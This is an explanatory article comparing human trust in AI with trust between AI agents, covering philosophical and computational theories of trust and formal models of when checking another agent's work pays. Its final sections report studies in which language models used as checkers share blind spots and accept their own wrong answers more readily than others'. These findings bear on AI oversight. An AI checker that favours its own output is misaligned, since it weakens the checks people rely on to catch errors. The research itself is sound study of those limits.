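# Human trust in AI and trust between AI agents: why they are different objects of research

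## The two kinds of trust and where the distinction comes from

Trust is a relation between one party and another that it depends on. Most research on trust and artificial intelligence (AI) concerns people who depend on machines, and covers how much they trust an AI system, why they trust it, and whether it deserves their trust. Since about 2024, a smaller literature has covered AI systems that depend on one another, for example when they exchange messages or hand each other work. Some of these researchers consider trust between AI systems a separate object of research, closer to trust between two people than to a person's trust in a machine.

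A woman who describes a new rash to a chatbot, reads that it is harmless, and cancels her doctor's appointment is trusting an AI. Trust between AI agents can arise when a manufacturer buys parts through a purchasing agent, a program that runs on a language model. The program queries a supplier's selling agent, which works the same way, about whether 400 bearings can arrive by Friday. It receives a promise that they will, places the order, and stops looking for another supplier.

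### The basic terms

The trustor is the party that trusts and has something to lose if the other fails. The trustee is the party on which the trustor's trust falls. The woman and the purchasing agent are trustors here, and the chatbot and the selling agent are trustees. (If the bearings come late, it is the manufacturer that pays, so the purchasing agent is a slightly odd trustor.)

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, because one expects that party to do something important to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Later authors, including many who write about AI, have adopted this definition. Under it, the woman's trust is her willingness to risk cancelling the appointment, rather than the cancellation itself.

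Reliance is acting on another's work or word, and it can occur without trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. The employee appears to trust his colleague, but he takes little risk. The purchasing agent might be in the same position if the supplier's contract carried a stiff penalty for late delivery. An observer who saw only the order could not tell whether the agent trusted the supplier, which is a problem for any study that infers trust from behaviour. Trust can also exist without reliance, when the trustor is willing to rely on someone but never has occasion to.

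Trustworthiness means the qualities of the trustee that would justify trust. People may still be suspicious of a trustee that has these qualities, or trust one that lacks them. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study from Google DeepMind and several universities, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) give an example close to the woman's case. If developers adapted a medical assistant to posts from an online forum where laypeople discuss their symptoms, its advice might well sound convincing but be unsafe.

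Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the trustee's actual reliability. Users can trust a system too much or too little. Gabriel and colleagues mention users who let an assistant manage their finances but know too little about finance to challenge it, and users who met an older version of a system and underrate the current one. They divide a user's trust in an assistant into competence trust (that it can do the job) and alignment trust (that the assistant, or the company that developed it, has the right motives and commitments towards the user). The woman with the rash may have both. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that someone who asks an AI for medical advice can come to expect the kind of commitment that a doctor owes a patient.

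A language-model agent is a large language model set up to act and exchange messages towards a goal. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces an answer. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the conversation starts.

The last two matter more for trust than they seem to. A person who has dealt with a supplier for ten years remembers the late deliveries, but a language model carries nothing over from one session to the next unless somebody puts the history into its context. To change how far one model trusts another without retraining it, an experimenter can therefore edit either the record of the conversation or the trustor's system prompt. A system prompt might tell the purchasing agent that this supplier has been dependable for years, and the agent may have no way to find out if that is false.

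### Two published wordings

*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of trust in a few lines on earlier research. The August 2025 preprint, by four researchers at Ghent University, compares several ways of building and measuring trust between language models. It lists questionnaires about trust in automated systems and studies of what determines human trust in AI, and describes the relationships they cover as "one-sided". It therefore calls its own setting, dyadic trust among language models, "clearly distinct" and presents it as a parallel to dyadic trust among humans. It gives no further reason for the distinction.

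Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026) rewrote the passage before publishing the paper the following July, in the proceedings of a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They now described human trust in AI as "asymmetric", because people use an AI system as a tool that "typically does not get anything out of the relationship", so nobody expects altruism or reciprocity towards it. The earlier version had called the two kinds of trust "clearly distinct", but in the published version they "argue" for the distinction.

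Someone who lends a colleague money may do it partly out of kindness, and partly because the colleague will return the favour one day. Neither motive applies much to the woman with the rash, who can't do the chatbot a favour. This difference also affects how trust is measured. Buyl and colleagues note that in experiments where people hand money to a partner who may or may not send some back, some participants hand it over even when the partner is not allowed to return any. Part of what looks like trust between people can therefore be generosity. That part should be missing from trust in a tool, if the published reason is right.

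"One-sided" and "asymmetric" mean different things, though. Trust is one-sided when it runs in one direction, as when the woman trusts the chatbot but the chatbot does not trust her. The asymmetry in the published version is in what each party gains. Parties who gain very unequally can still trust each other, and trust can be one-sided even when both parties benefit. In research on relationships between firms, "asymmetric" instead means that two partners trust each other to different degrees. Readers therefore need to check which meaning an author intends.

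The published reason also depends on the words "used as a tool" and "typically", which base the distinction on the role a system plays. But a purchasing agent is the manufacturer's tool just as much as the chatbot is the woman's. Whether the selling agent gains something from the sale that a chatbot does not gain from answering a medical question depends on what a theory of trust requires of a trustee.

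Not every account of trust allows a deep distinction between kinds of trust. The psychologist John Rempel, whose questionnaire for couples Buyl and colleagues adapted, now describes the core of trust as the certainty a person attaches to an expectation. On that view, almost anything can be a target of trust, and in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel lists self-driving cars and artificial intelligence alongside institutions and social norms. Trust in a spouse and trust in a chatbot would then be the same process with different objects.

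*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts trust in AI programming tools by whether the trustor is an individual developer, another AI agent, or an organisation. It links each to an older line of research. For developers, this is the study of automation, including operators who trust a machine too much or too little. For agents, it is computational trust, which concerns how artificial agents can make trust-based decisions under uncertainty. Trust between artificial agents was thus a research subject before language models, although the agents were very different. Sorting by trustor is easier than applying the criterion in the published Buyl paper, because it does not require a view on what a tool gains. For the same reason, it offers less of an argument that the two kinds of trust should behave differently. The framework is also conceptual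 and has not yet been tested experimentally.

Pranav V and colleagues also raise a difficulty with treating trust as a relation between two parties. In systems such as ChatDev, language-model agents divide up the design, coding and testing of a program, and each passes its output to the next. A developer may approve the design and never reread it. When a coding agent then writes the program from that design, the developer relies on the design agent through the coding agent. Who trusts whom therefore depends on the piece of work in question, and an early mistake can pass through several stages before anyone checks it.

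### Two meanings of "dyadic"

In psychology, dyadic trust is trust in one specific other person (a dyad is a pair), as opposed to a general disposition to trust people. An older questionnaire by Julian Rotter measures the general disposition, with items such as whether parents usually keep their promises. Mayer and colleagues presented their account as a model of dyadic trust because it deals with a particular trustor and a particular trustee. Rempel and his co-authors had similarly argued in 1985 that people may enter a relationship with a general level of trust, but the level that emerges is "a unique property of that specific dyad".

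None of this requires the trust to be mutual. The questionnaire in *Trust Scale* (Rempel and Holmes, 1986) asks one person to rate statements about "my partner" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), for instance that the partner is thoroughly dependable when something important is at stake. It does not measure the partner's own trust. *The Dyadic Trust Scale* (Larzelere and Huston, 1980) studied both members of couples and found that partners reciprocated trust more than they reciprocated love or depth of self-disclosure. The result could have been different, because the scale does not define dyadic trust as reciprocal.

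The word also suggests trust that runs in both directions, which is better called "mutual trust". The two are easily confused. Korsgaard, in *Reciprocal Trust*, points out that trust between people is usually defined as unidirectional, a state of mind in one individual, although it arises where two parties deal with each other to their mutual benefit. Scholars of business relationships long assumed that if one firm trusts another, the other trusts it back, and some expected mismatched pairs to be rare and short-lived. Graebner, Lumineau and Fudge Kamal (2020) reviewed this literature and found that evidence for the assumption had been scarce from the start. McEvily, Zaheer and Fudge Kamal (2017), in *Mutual and Exclusive*, also stress that two trading partners' expectations routinely differ. If that holds for firms with contracts and years of shared history, it would be rash to assume symmetry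 between two language models, so trust has to be measured in each direction.

Buyl and colleagues use "dyadic" in the psychologists' sense, but measure trust in only one direction. One model in each pair is the trustor and the other is the trustee, whose task is to win the trustor's trust. They then ask the trustor a fixed question in the trustee's name. Trust is high when the trustor model assigns a high probability, π(*a* | *H*, *q*; *s*), to the answer *a* that counts as the most trusting, given the conversation so far *H*, the question *q* and the trustor's system prompt *s*. The setup has no matching quantity for the trustee, which Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that they study "trust-like behavior" with instruments made for humans, and do not claim that language models trust in a psychological sense.

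So if "one-sided" describes what researchers measure, it fits this experiment as well as it fits a survey of chatbot users. Two-way conversation does not separate the two cases either, because the chatbot also answers the woman. The 2026 wording is stronger because it bases the distinction on what the trustee has at stake, which would still differ even if both studies measured trust in only one direction. "Dyadic trust" is best kept for trust in a particular party, in a pair where each can respond to the other, whether or not the trust is mutual.

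### Four pairings

Either a person or an AI system can be the trustor or the trustee, so there are four pairings, three of which have already come up. In the fourth, an AI system trusts a person. Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover (2025) studied this pairing in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models Trust Humans*. According to Buyl and colleagues, the study tested how an applicant's competence, benevolence and integrity affect a model's decisions, such as whether to accept a loan request.

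| Trustor → trustee | Example | Work on this pairing | With the roles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person → person | One spouse counts on the other in a crisis | Rempel and Holmes; Mayer and colleagues | Person → person |
| Person → AI | A woman accepts a chatbot's answer about a rash | Gabriel and colleagues; Pranav V and colleagues, on developers | AI → person |
| AI → person | A language model decides on an applicant's loan request | Lerman and Dover | Person → AI |
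| AI → AI | A purchasing agent accepts a selling agent's delivery promise | Buyl and colleagues; Pranav V and colleagues, on agents | AI → AI |

The last column partly explains the appeal of the term "one-sided". When two people or two AI systems swap roles, the pairing stays the same, and a researcher can put the same questions to both. Swapping a person and an AI system changes the pairing, so a researcher who wants to know whether their trust is mutual needs both a survey for the person and a set of prompts for the model. Human trust in AI may look more one-sided than it is because few studies cover both directions.

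The AI → AI row also covers different situations. Buyl and colleagues always used the same language model for trustor and trustee, which they say is still common in systems with several agents because it avoids the work of managing different models. But a purchasing agent and a selling agent from two companies may well run on different models, and their owners have conflicting interests.

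## What theories of trust require of each party

Buyl and colleagues separate trust between language models from human trust in AI in two sentences. Written out in full, their argument runs:

1. A person who trusts an AI system uses it as a tool.
2. A tool has no stake in the relationship, because it gains nothing from it.
3. Where one party has no stake, nobody expects reciprocity (the return of good treatment for good and bad for bad).
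4. Trust between people involves reciprocity.
5. Two conversing language models resemble two people.

Therefore, trust between language models differs in kind from a person's trust in an AI. This argument depends on a premise about trust between people that the paper leaves unstated. It also holds only if language models resemble people in their stakes and reciprocity, not just in how they talk.

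### Tools, stakes and favours

The word "tool" suits automation well. Israelsen and Ahmed's (2018) survey of ways to adjust users' trust in autonomous systems, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, begins with a diagram of a "one-way" trust relationship. The user delegates a task, and the machine may carry it out in any way that respects the user's goals and constraints. Its behaviour can raise or lower the user's trust, but the diagram does not include trust in the user. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) mentions pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. It would be odd to say that those pilots expected the autopilot to reciprocate.

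The word "tool" fits chatbots less well. Gabriel and colleagues describe efforts to develop AI assistants that can work as planners, tutors, relationship counsellors and even companions or friends. Schwartz, Yaeli and Shlomov (2023), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents*, argue that the factors behind trust between people also apply, with some adaptation, to trust in AI agents. Their reasons are that people share some norms with virtual agents, and that AI agents can now understand and produce ordinary language. One of these factors is faith, which they explain as a commitment to shared goals and values, and people don't have that kind of faith in simple tools such as drills.

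A chatbot gains nothing even if the woman thanks it for its advice about her rash, so a defender of the argument can fairly reply that friendly treatment doesn't give it a stake. But the premise about reciprocity concerns what people expect, and people can expect things from a machine that it can't provide. Schwartz and colleagues warn that human-like features may set unrealistic expectations, so that trust later fails. Questionnaires about how users see the relationship can help to show how many of them expect anything in return.

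Trust between people doesn't always involve reciprocity. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 article where most recent philosophy of trust begins, discusses the case of infants. An infant trusts its parents enough to accept food from them, but it has no concept of an exchange. The parents' duty doesn't depend on the child repaying them later, either. They would owe it the same care if they knew it would die within ten years.

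If reciprocity is merely common between people, the argument shows only that human trust in AI lacks something that human relationships often have. Mutual vulnerability might be a better criterion. Baier points out that parents are also vulnerable to their child, and increasingly so as the child grows up. The woman's chatbot, however, is not vulnerable to her. But this criterion would distinguish human trust in AI from trust between AI agents only if language models were vulnerable to each other.

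The supposed resemblance between two language models and two people is the weakest part of the argument. The models Buyl and colleagues tested included GPT-4o, which the public also used as a chatbot. If GPT-4o gains nothing from answering the woman's question, it is hard to see what it gains from answering another copy of itself. The conversations in the experiment also lasted a single session, without persistent memory, so a model that did its partner a favour could never have it returned in a later session.

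One could reply that reciprocity is a pattern of behaviour and needs no real stake. A very short program can repay cooperation with cooperation, and an experimenter can give a model a stake of sorts by telling it that it has money to invest. But a developer could also make a chatbot reciprocate with its users. Both the chatbot and the selling agent can reciprocate if reciprocity is only behaviour, and probably neither can if it requires having something to gain. Either way, any difference between them would come from how people set them up.

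### Goodwill, betrayal and self-interest

A fuller theory of trust might support the distinction better than reciprocity does. People rely on chairs and on the weather, but philosophers widely accept that trust is more than this kind of reliance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. They disagree about what else trust requires and which party has to supply it.

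For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the trustee's goodwill. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits rather than his goodwill towards them. On her account, trusting others means letting them take care of something one cares about, with some discretion over how they do it. A plumber or a surgeon needs this discretion to do the job well, but can also use it to hide bad work. Baier explicitly includes firms and nations as trustees, so a trustee need not be a human being.

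A chatbot has wide discretion in how it answers a medical question, but whether it has goodwill depends on how broadly the word is used. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, a philosophy thesis that reviews these theories, describes the same difficulty in Karen Jones's work. Jones defined trust as optimism about the trustee's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the thought of being trusted will move the trustee "directly and favorably". She later worried that a narrow notion of goodwill would exclude trust in strangers, while a broad one would cover any positive motive and so mean very little. A chatbot trained to be helpful might have goodwill in the broad sense. It has none in the narrow sense, so the woman can only rely on it, as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time.

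Baier's account requires little intellect of the trustor, since an infant qualifies, but the trustor has to care about something. Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, add that trust combines belief, feeling and will. People notice the feeling mostly when they lose it, for example when they leave a friendly neighbourhood for a tense one. An AI purchasing agent may not meet the requirement to care, since having instructions to obtain 400 bearings is not obviously a way of caring about them.

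Richard Holton instead located the difference between trust and reliance in the trustor. In Kearns's summary, Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. He argued that trusting someone means relying on them from a "participant stance", which includes a readiness to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they help. Trust doesn't require believing that they will succeed. For example, a student in a drama class can decide to fall backwards into a partner's arms without being sure that the partner will catch her.

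On Holton's account, human trust in AI is closer to trust between people than trust between AIs is, because whoever trusts must be ready to feel betrayed. A user who would feel betrayed by a chatbot's bad advice meets this requirement, even if it makes little sense to resent a chatbot. An AI purchasing agent would have to meet it too, and there is no good reason to think that it does.

Baier thinks that adults can't trust on request. If somebody says "Trust me!", they either trust that person already or need a reason to start. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues similarly that practical reasons bear on reliance but not on trust. A cash reward could give the woman a reason to rely on the chatbot, but it wouldn't make her trust it. An experimenter can write a relationship of trust into a language model's system prompt. Some of these prompts describe a long collaboration with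 the partner, which works like evidence. A prompt that only ordered the model to accept whatever its partner said would produce reliance, which most of these philosophers would hesitate to call trust.

On the political scientist Russell Hardin's account of trust as "encapsulated interest", I trust you when I think you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. This requires neither goodwill nor a readiness to feel betrayed. It fits the bearings example fairly well, since the supplier presumably wants more orders, but that interest belongs to the supplier rather than the selling agent. A selling agent that keeps no memory of its customers has no relationship to protect, and neither does a chatbot that will not remember the woman tomorrow.

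### Beliefs, goals and track records

Theories from management research and engineering are less demanding. Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make a trustee seem trustworthy: ability, benevolence (wanting to do the trustor good, apart from any profit) and integrity (keeping to principles that the trustor accepts). Perceptions of these qualities influence trust but are not part of its definition, so the woman could trust the chatbot for its ability alone. The definition does require the trustor to have a willingness to be vulnerable, which a purchasing agent has only if "willingness" can mean a disposition to act.

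Israelsen and Ahmed use a similar definition for AI, with benevolence, integrity and competence as examples of what a trustor considers. When they discuss what designers can do about users' trust, however, they concentrate on competence, predictability and whether the situation seems normal, and mostly leave out benevolence. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help the trustor reach their goals when the trustor is uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be automation, which they define as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. That definition is broad enough to include a language model, but their trustor is a person.

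Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed their theory of trust with artificial agents in mind. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory as requiring that the trustor have a goal and believe that the trustee is able and willing to perform an action that will achieve it. The purchasing agent could meet these conditions if an instruction counts as a goal and a stored estimate counts as a belief. The selling agent's willingness might be no more than its instruction to sell.

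Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, goes furthest in this direction. She analyses "e-trust", or trust in digital settings, and is one of the few philosophers to make an artificial agent the trustor. Her agents have no mental states or feelings. They are rational in the economist's sense, and they trust according to a calculation:

- The agent divides the number of times that the potential trustee has succeeded at a similar task by the number of times that it has tried.
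- It compares the result with a threshold, which the designer may fix or the agents may work out from average performance. The threshold has to be high enough that delegation is a better bet than doing the task oneself.
- If the result is above the threshold, the agent delegates the task and does not supervise it.

Suppose the selling agent has kept 46 of its last 50 delivery promises. Its score is 0.92, so the purchasing agent would trust it at a threshold of 0.9. The score measures only whether the selling agent keeps delivery promises, not whether it keeps customers' data private. A newcomer with no record gets no trust. Two such agents can still deal with each other, as Crusoe and Friday did at first, and trust may develop from the results.

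Taddeo also denies that trust is itself a relation between two agents. If *A* buys goods *g* from *B*, she writes the purchase as P(*A*, *B*, *g*) and trust as a property of the purchase, T(P(*A*, *B*, *g*)). Otherwise, she argues, anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust that seller as a lawyer or an astronaut. The property consists in the effort that the trustor saves, which she turns into a measure:

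y = (1 − 2x)³

Here *x* is the share of its resources that the trustor uses, for instance to supervise the trustee or redo its work, and *y* is the level of trust. Trust is 1 when the trustor uses none of its resources, 0.125 when it uses a quarter, 0 when it uses half, and −1 (complete distrust) when it uses all of them. Taddeo allows other odd powers for friendlier or more dangerous settings. With a fifth power, trust is about 0.03 when the trustor uses a quarter of its resources. The choice of power is not based on data, so the numbers are best read as a ranking.

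The formula can also mislead. It would attribute a high level of trust to a purchasing agent that skips its checks only because of a penalty clause. Taddeo's definition excludes this case because it requires the trustor to have chosen the trustee for its trustworthiness.

The simplest notion is what Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls the predictive sense of trust. It is reliance plus a belief that things will turn out well, as when someone trusts the ice to hold their weight. Such trust can be disappointed but not betrayed.

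| Account | What the trustor needs | What the trustee needs | Machine as trustor? | Machine as trustee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baier; Jones | Something it cares about; confidence in the other's goodwill | Goodwill | No | Only if goodwill is read very broadly |
| Holton | Readiness to feel betrayed or grateful | To be a target of that attitude | No | Yes, if the attitude need not be appropriate |
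| Hardin | Interests, and a view of the other's incentives | A reason to keep the relationship going | On its owner's behalf | Through the firm behind it |
| Mayer and colleagues | Willingness to be vulnerable | Perceived ability, benevolence, integrity | If willingness is a disposition to act | Yes, mainly for ability |
| Lee and See | An attitude towards the agent | To be able to help with a goal | Not covered | Yes |
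| Castelfranchi and Falcone | A goal; beliefs about the other | Ability and willingness | If goals and beliefs need no feelings | On the same condition |
| Taddeo | A goal; a way to assess past results | A good record at the task | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive trust | Reliance and an expectation | Predictable behaviour | Yes | Yes |

The theories that most easily accept machines as both truster and trusted also give the least support to a difference in kind between human trust in AI and trust between AI agents. Under Taddeo's general definition, which she extends to human beings, a person and a program can both trust the selling agent, though they may judge it by different criteria. Theories that treat trust between people as special have trouble with a machine in at least one of the roles. *What is the model of trust for multi-agent systems?* (Durante, 2010) reports an argument that only reliance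 applies to artificial agents, because predictability is what matters in their dealings. Anyone who accepts that argument can still study how far one language model relies on another, but would have to give up the parallel with trust between people.

### Software agents before language models

Research on computational trust goes back at least to Stephen Marsh's doctoral thesis of 1994, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, which gave artificial agents a number for how far they trusted one another. He distinguished an agent's general trust in another agent from its trust in that agent in a particular situation, which he calculated roughly as:

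trust in the situation = usefulness × importance × general trust

The agent cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises with the risk and falls with the other agent's apparent competence. An agent might therefore trust a partner with a small order but not with a large one.

Later researchers added reputation, which lets an agent learn from others' experiences. Taddeo gives the example of Web of Trust, a service that combined many users' ratings of a website into one score, so that someone who had never visited the site could still judge it. Other systems, such as the beta reputation system, turn counts of good and bad outcomes into a probability. Software agents that looked for sellers and negotiated with them, like the purchasing agent in the bearings example, existed by the late 1990s.

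Debnath and colleagues contrast these numerical models with "socio-cognitive" ones such as Castelfranchi and Falcone's. Numerical models work well in structured settings but leave out goals, intentions and context. Socio-cognitive models include them but are hard to build, because someone has to represent beliefs and intentions in a form a program can use.

In both approaches, an agent needed a model of trust because it could not be sure what another agent would do. Neither relied on the agents having stakes of their own. This offers a more modest basis for studying trust between AI systems separately. The trustor is a program, so a researcher can inspect or change how it decides, which is much harder with a person. In Taddeo's model, "one knows exactly the criteria" by which the agent decides, since the designer set either the criteria or the rules for learning them.

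This advantage largely disappears with language models, because their developers train them on huge amounts of text and do not write down a criterion for trust. A researcher can control a model's input, but has to find out by experiment how it affects the model's decisions.

Free conversation also gives the trustee new ways to influence the trustor. In a reputation system, the selling agent can improve its score only through deliveries or ratings, whether honest or not. In a conversation, it can also explain last month's delay, promise to do better, or flatter the purchasing agent. Buyl and colleagues tried to build trust through three rounds of small talk, which Taddeo's rational agent would ignore because it contains no record of performance.

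A trustor can rely on what another party says. In a later example from Taddeo, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store down the road is closed. Because Bob trusts her, he looks for another shop instead of walking over to check. The older models of trust can handle this if Bob keeps a tally of Alice's true and false statements. A language model may have no such tally for another model, and may have to judge a statement by how plausible it sounds or by what the speaker says about its own reliability.

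Conversation may, however, finally make the socio-cognitive theories usable. Debnath and colleagues gave language models a description of trust based on Castelfranchi and Falcone, then five successive dialogues between a fictional professor and a prospective PhD student. GPT-4o judged that trust grew after the student acted on the professor's advice and was strained after the student missed a second deadline without asking for help. It also credited the professor with advice he never gave. The pilot study tested GPT-4o as an observer of trust between two people, so it doesn't show whether the model would apply the same reasoning to its own partner.

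### The people behind the agents

The purchasing agent works for the manufacturer and the selling agent for the supplier. In law and economics, the two companies are called principals because the agents act on their behalf. If the bearings are late, the manufacturer loses money and the supplier loses a customer. One could therefore object that the trust is between the companies, or the people who run them, and that the two programs only convey it.

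In Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's definition, a trustor expects to gain by trusting, but when the trustor is an artificial agent, they allow the expectation to belong to its designer. Hardin's theory also seems to apply to the companies rather than their agents, since only the companies have a reason to keep the relationship going.

Margaret Urban Walker's airline example, which Kearns retells, is a partial answer. A passenger who loses her seat because the airline has sold it twice may well feel betrayed, though she has never met the ticketing staff or software engineers responsible. Walker argues that the passenger trusts a way of organising work that is supposed to make people do their jobs properly, whoever they are. If trust can attach to an organisation in this way, a selling agent can be part of what the manufacturer trusts without itself being a trustee.

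A stronger answer is that agents can judge a promise differently from their principals. The manufacturer may have trusted the supplier for ten years, while its purchasing agent, which has none of that history in its context, rejects a good promise. Or the manufacturer may be wary of the supplier, while the agent accepts a promise because it came with a friendly explanation. Interviews with the two managers would reveal neither problem, and both problems matter more when the managers give their agents more discretion. But the objection is right about blame. After a late delivery, the manufacturer can sue the supplier or resent it, and the purchasing agent can do neither. So it seems reasonable to look for betrayal between the companies and reliance between their agents.

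The risk of a conflict of interest depends more on who instructs the trustee than on whether the trustor is a human or an AI. Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as one that acts on behalf of its user, in line with that user's expectations. The selling agent acts on behalf of the seller. If a human buyer at the manufacturer asked it about the bearings herself, she would face the same conflict of interest as the purchasing agent and have the same reason to doubt the answer.

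Many agents, however, work for the same principal. When a design agent and a coding agent belong to one company's software team and the first hands its plan to the second, there is no second company to trust. The coding agent may still accept the plan as it stands or check it first, and the company has a reason to care which it does.

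## Formal models: trusting a tool and trusting a partner who responds

Whether a coding agent should check the design agent's plan can partly be calculated. A check takes time and computing power, and it helps only if the plan contains an error that the check would catch. The woman with the rash can make a similar calculation about whether to pay for a doctor's appointment to check the chatbot's answer.

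This calculation treats the quality of the work as fixed. That is reasonable for a finished plan, but less so for a partner who may behave differently once trusted. Economists study such partners with the trust game, in which one player risks money on another's willingness to return some of it. Psychologists use the social relations model, which separates trust in a particular partner from a general readiness to trust, and can show whether that partner trusts back.

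### When checking pays

Suppose that a trustee's work is right with probability *p*, and that an error nobody catches costs the trustor *L*. A check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors. A trustor that never checks loses (1 − p)L on average. One that always checks pays *c* and still loses (1 − d)(1 − p)L to the errors that slip through. Checking is therefore cheaper when

d(1 − p)L > c

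With p = 0.9, L = 20 and c = 1, never checking leads to an average loss of 2. A check that catches 90% of errors prevents an average loss of 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8, which is more than c, so always checking lowers the average loss, including c, to 1.2. If the check catches only 40% of errors, it prevents 0.8, and always checking raises the average loss to 2.2. Always checking and never checking give the same average loss when the check catches half of the errors.

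The same condition gives the reliability at which a trustor should stop checking, p = 1 − c/(dL). This is 94.4% for the good check and 87.5% for the poor one, so a trustor with a poor check has reason to accept unchecked work from a less reliable partner. This makes behavioural measures of trust harder to interpret, because an agent that rarely checks may expect good work or may just lack a useful way to check it.

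The formula leaves out false alarms. If the good check also rejects 10% of sound plans, and each rejection wastes work worth 5, the check's value falls by 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45. It would still be worth running here, but its value would exceed its cost by only just over a third.

A check is also worthless if its result can't change what the trustor does next. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios about relying on imperfect partners and calculated the lowest-cost choice at each of three stages. In 17 of them, neither of the two available tests would have lowered later costs. In another, a trial of a junior source cost 0.30 but reduced expected later costs by only 0.046.

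The formula is the same whether or not the trustor or the trustee is a person, but the kind of pairing affects the values that go into it, especially *d*. The woman can't judge medical advice well herself, so she has to pay a doctor for a better check. A language model may know plenty of medicine and still be a poor check on another model if both tend to make the same mistakes.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

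One way to check an answer is to have a second model answer the same question and look for disagreement. How many errors this catches depends on how strongly the two models' errors correlate. The correlation is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. For questions with two possible answers, and two models with the same error rate *e* and error correlation *r*,

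d = (1 − e)(1 − r)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time give *d* = 0.9, as in the good check above. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, *d* falls to about 0.4 and the check is no longer worth doing.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies, to judge which of two responses was better in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for such judges. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.68. With an error rate of 10%, that interval puts *d* between about 0.29 and 0.52, so the check in the worked example is probably not worthwhile.

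Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the test. If a reference answer is wrong, three good judges will all appear to err on it. Such mistakes matter more when the judges make few errors of their own. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the reference answers barely changed the correlation among ten judges, but those judges were weaker, and real labelling mistakes need not be random.

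Choosing a model from another company did not help much. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) was only 0.07. Going by these averages, a small open-weight model would catch roughly 57% of a leading model's errors, compared with about 52% for another leading model. But the small model would also reject about a third of the right answers, because it is so often wrong itself.

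Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The mean error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

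For Kohli's panel of nine models, this gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind can't raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

When a question has several wrong answers, a second model that is also wrong can still alert the trustor to an error by giving a different wrong answer. However, models often give the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

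The problem seems to persist as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when they have different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. With better models, the trustee makes fewer errors, but the checker may miss a larger share of those that remain.

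Measured directly, *d* is lower still when models check their own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then judge those answers in a fresh context. The models accepted 71% of the wrong answers, so *d* was about 0.29. They also judged one another's wrong answers, without being told which model had produced them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. A copy of a model is therefore not an independent checker of that model's work, even in a fresh context.

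Whether a model catches an error can also depend on where the error appears to come from. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites an earlier result for 14 open models, in which 64.5% of errors survived when a model checked its own output, although models caught the same errors when they came from outside. This is mildly encouraging for a coding agent that receives another agent's plan. But the paper also describes a limit on repeated checks. If all the checkers share a blind spot that contains 60% of errors, ten checks will together catch at most 40%, at ten times the cost of one.

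Reviews by two different models may catch more errors than two reviews by the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. One review by that model in a new session and one by GPT-5.4, a stronger outside model, together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the mixture. Song also excluded some records of uncertain origin. Planted errors are not necessarily the ones the original model would have made, so the experiment tests shared blind spots only indirectly.

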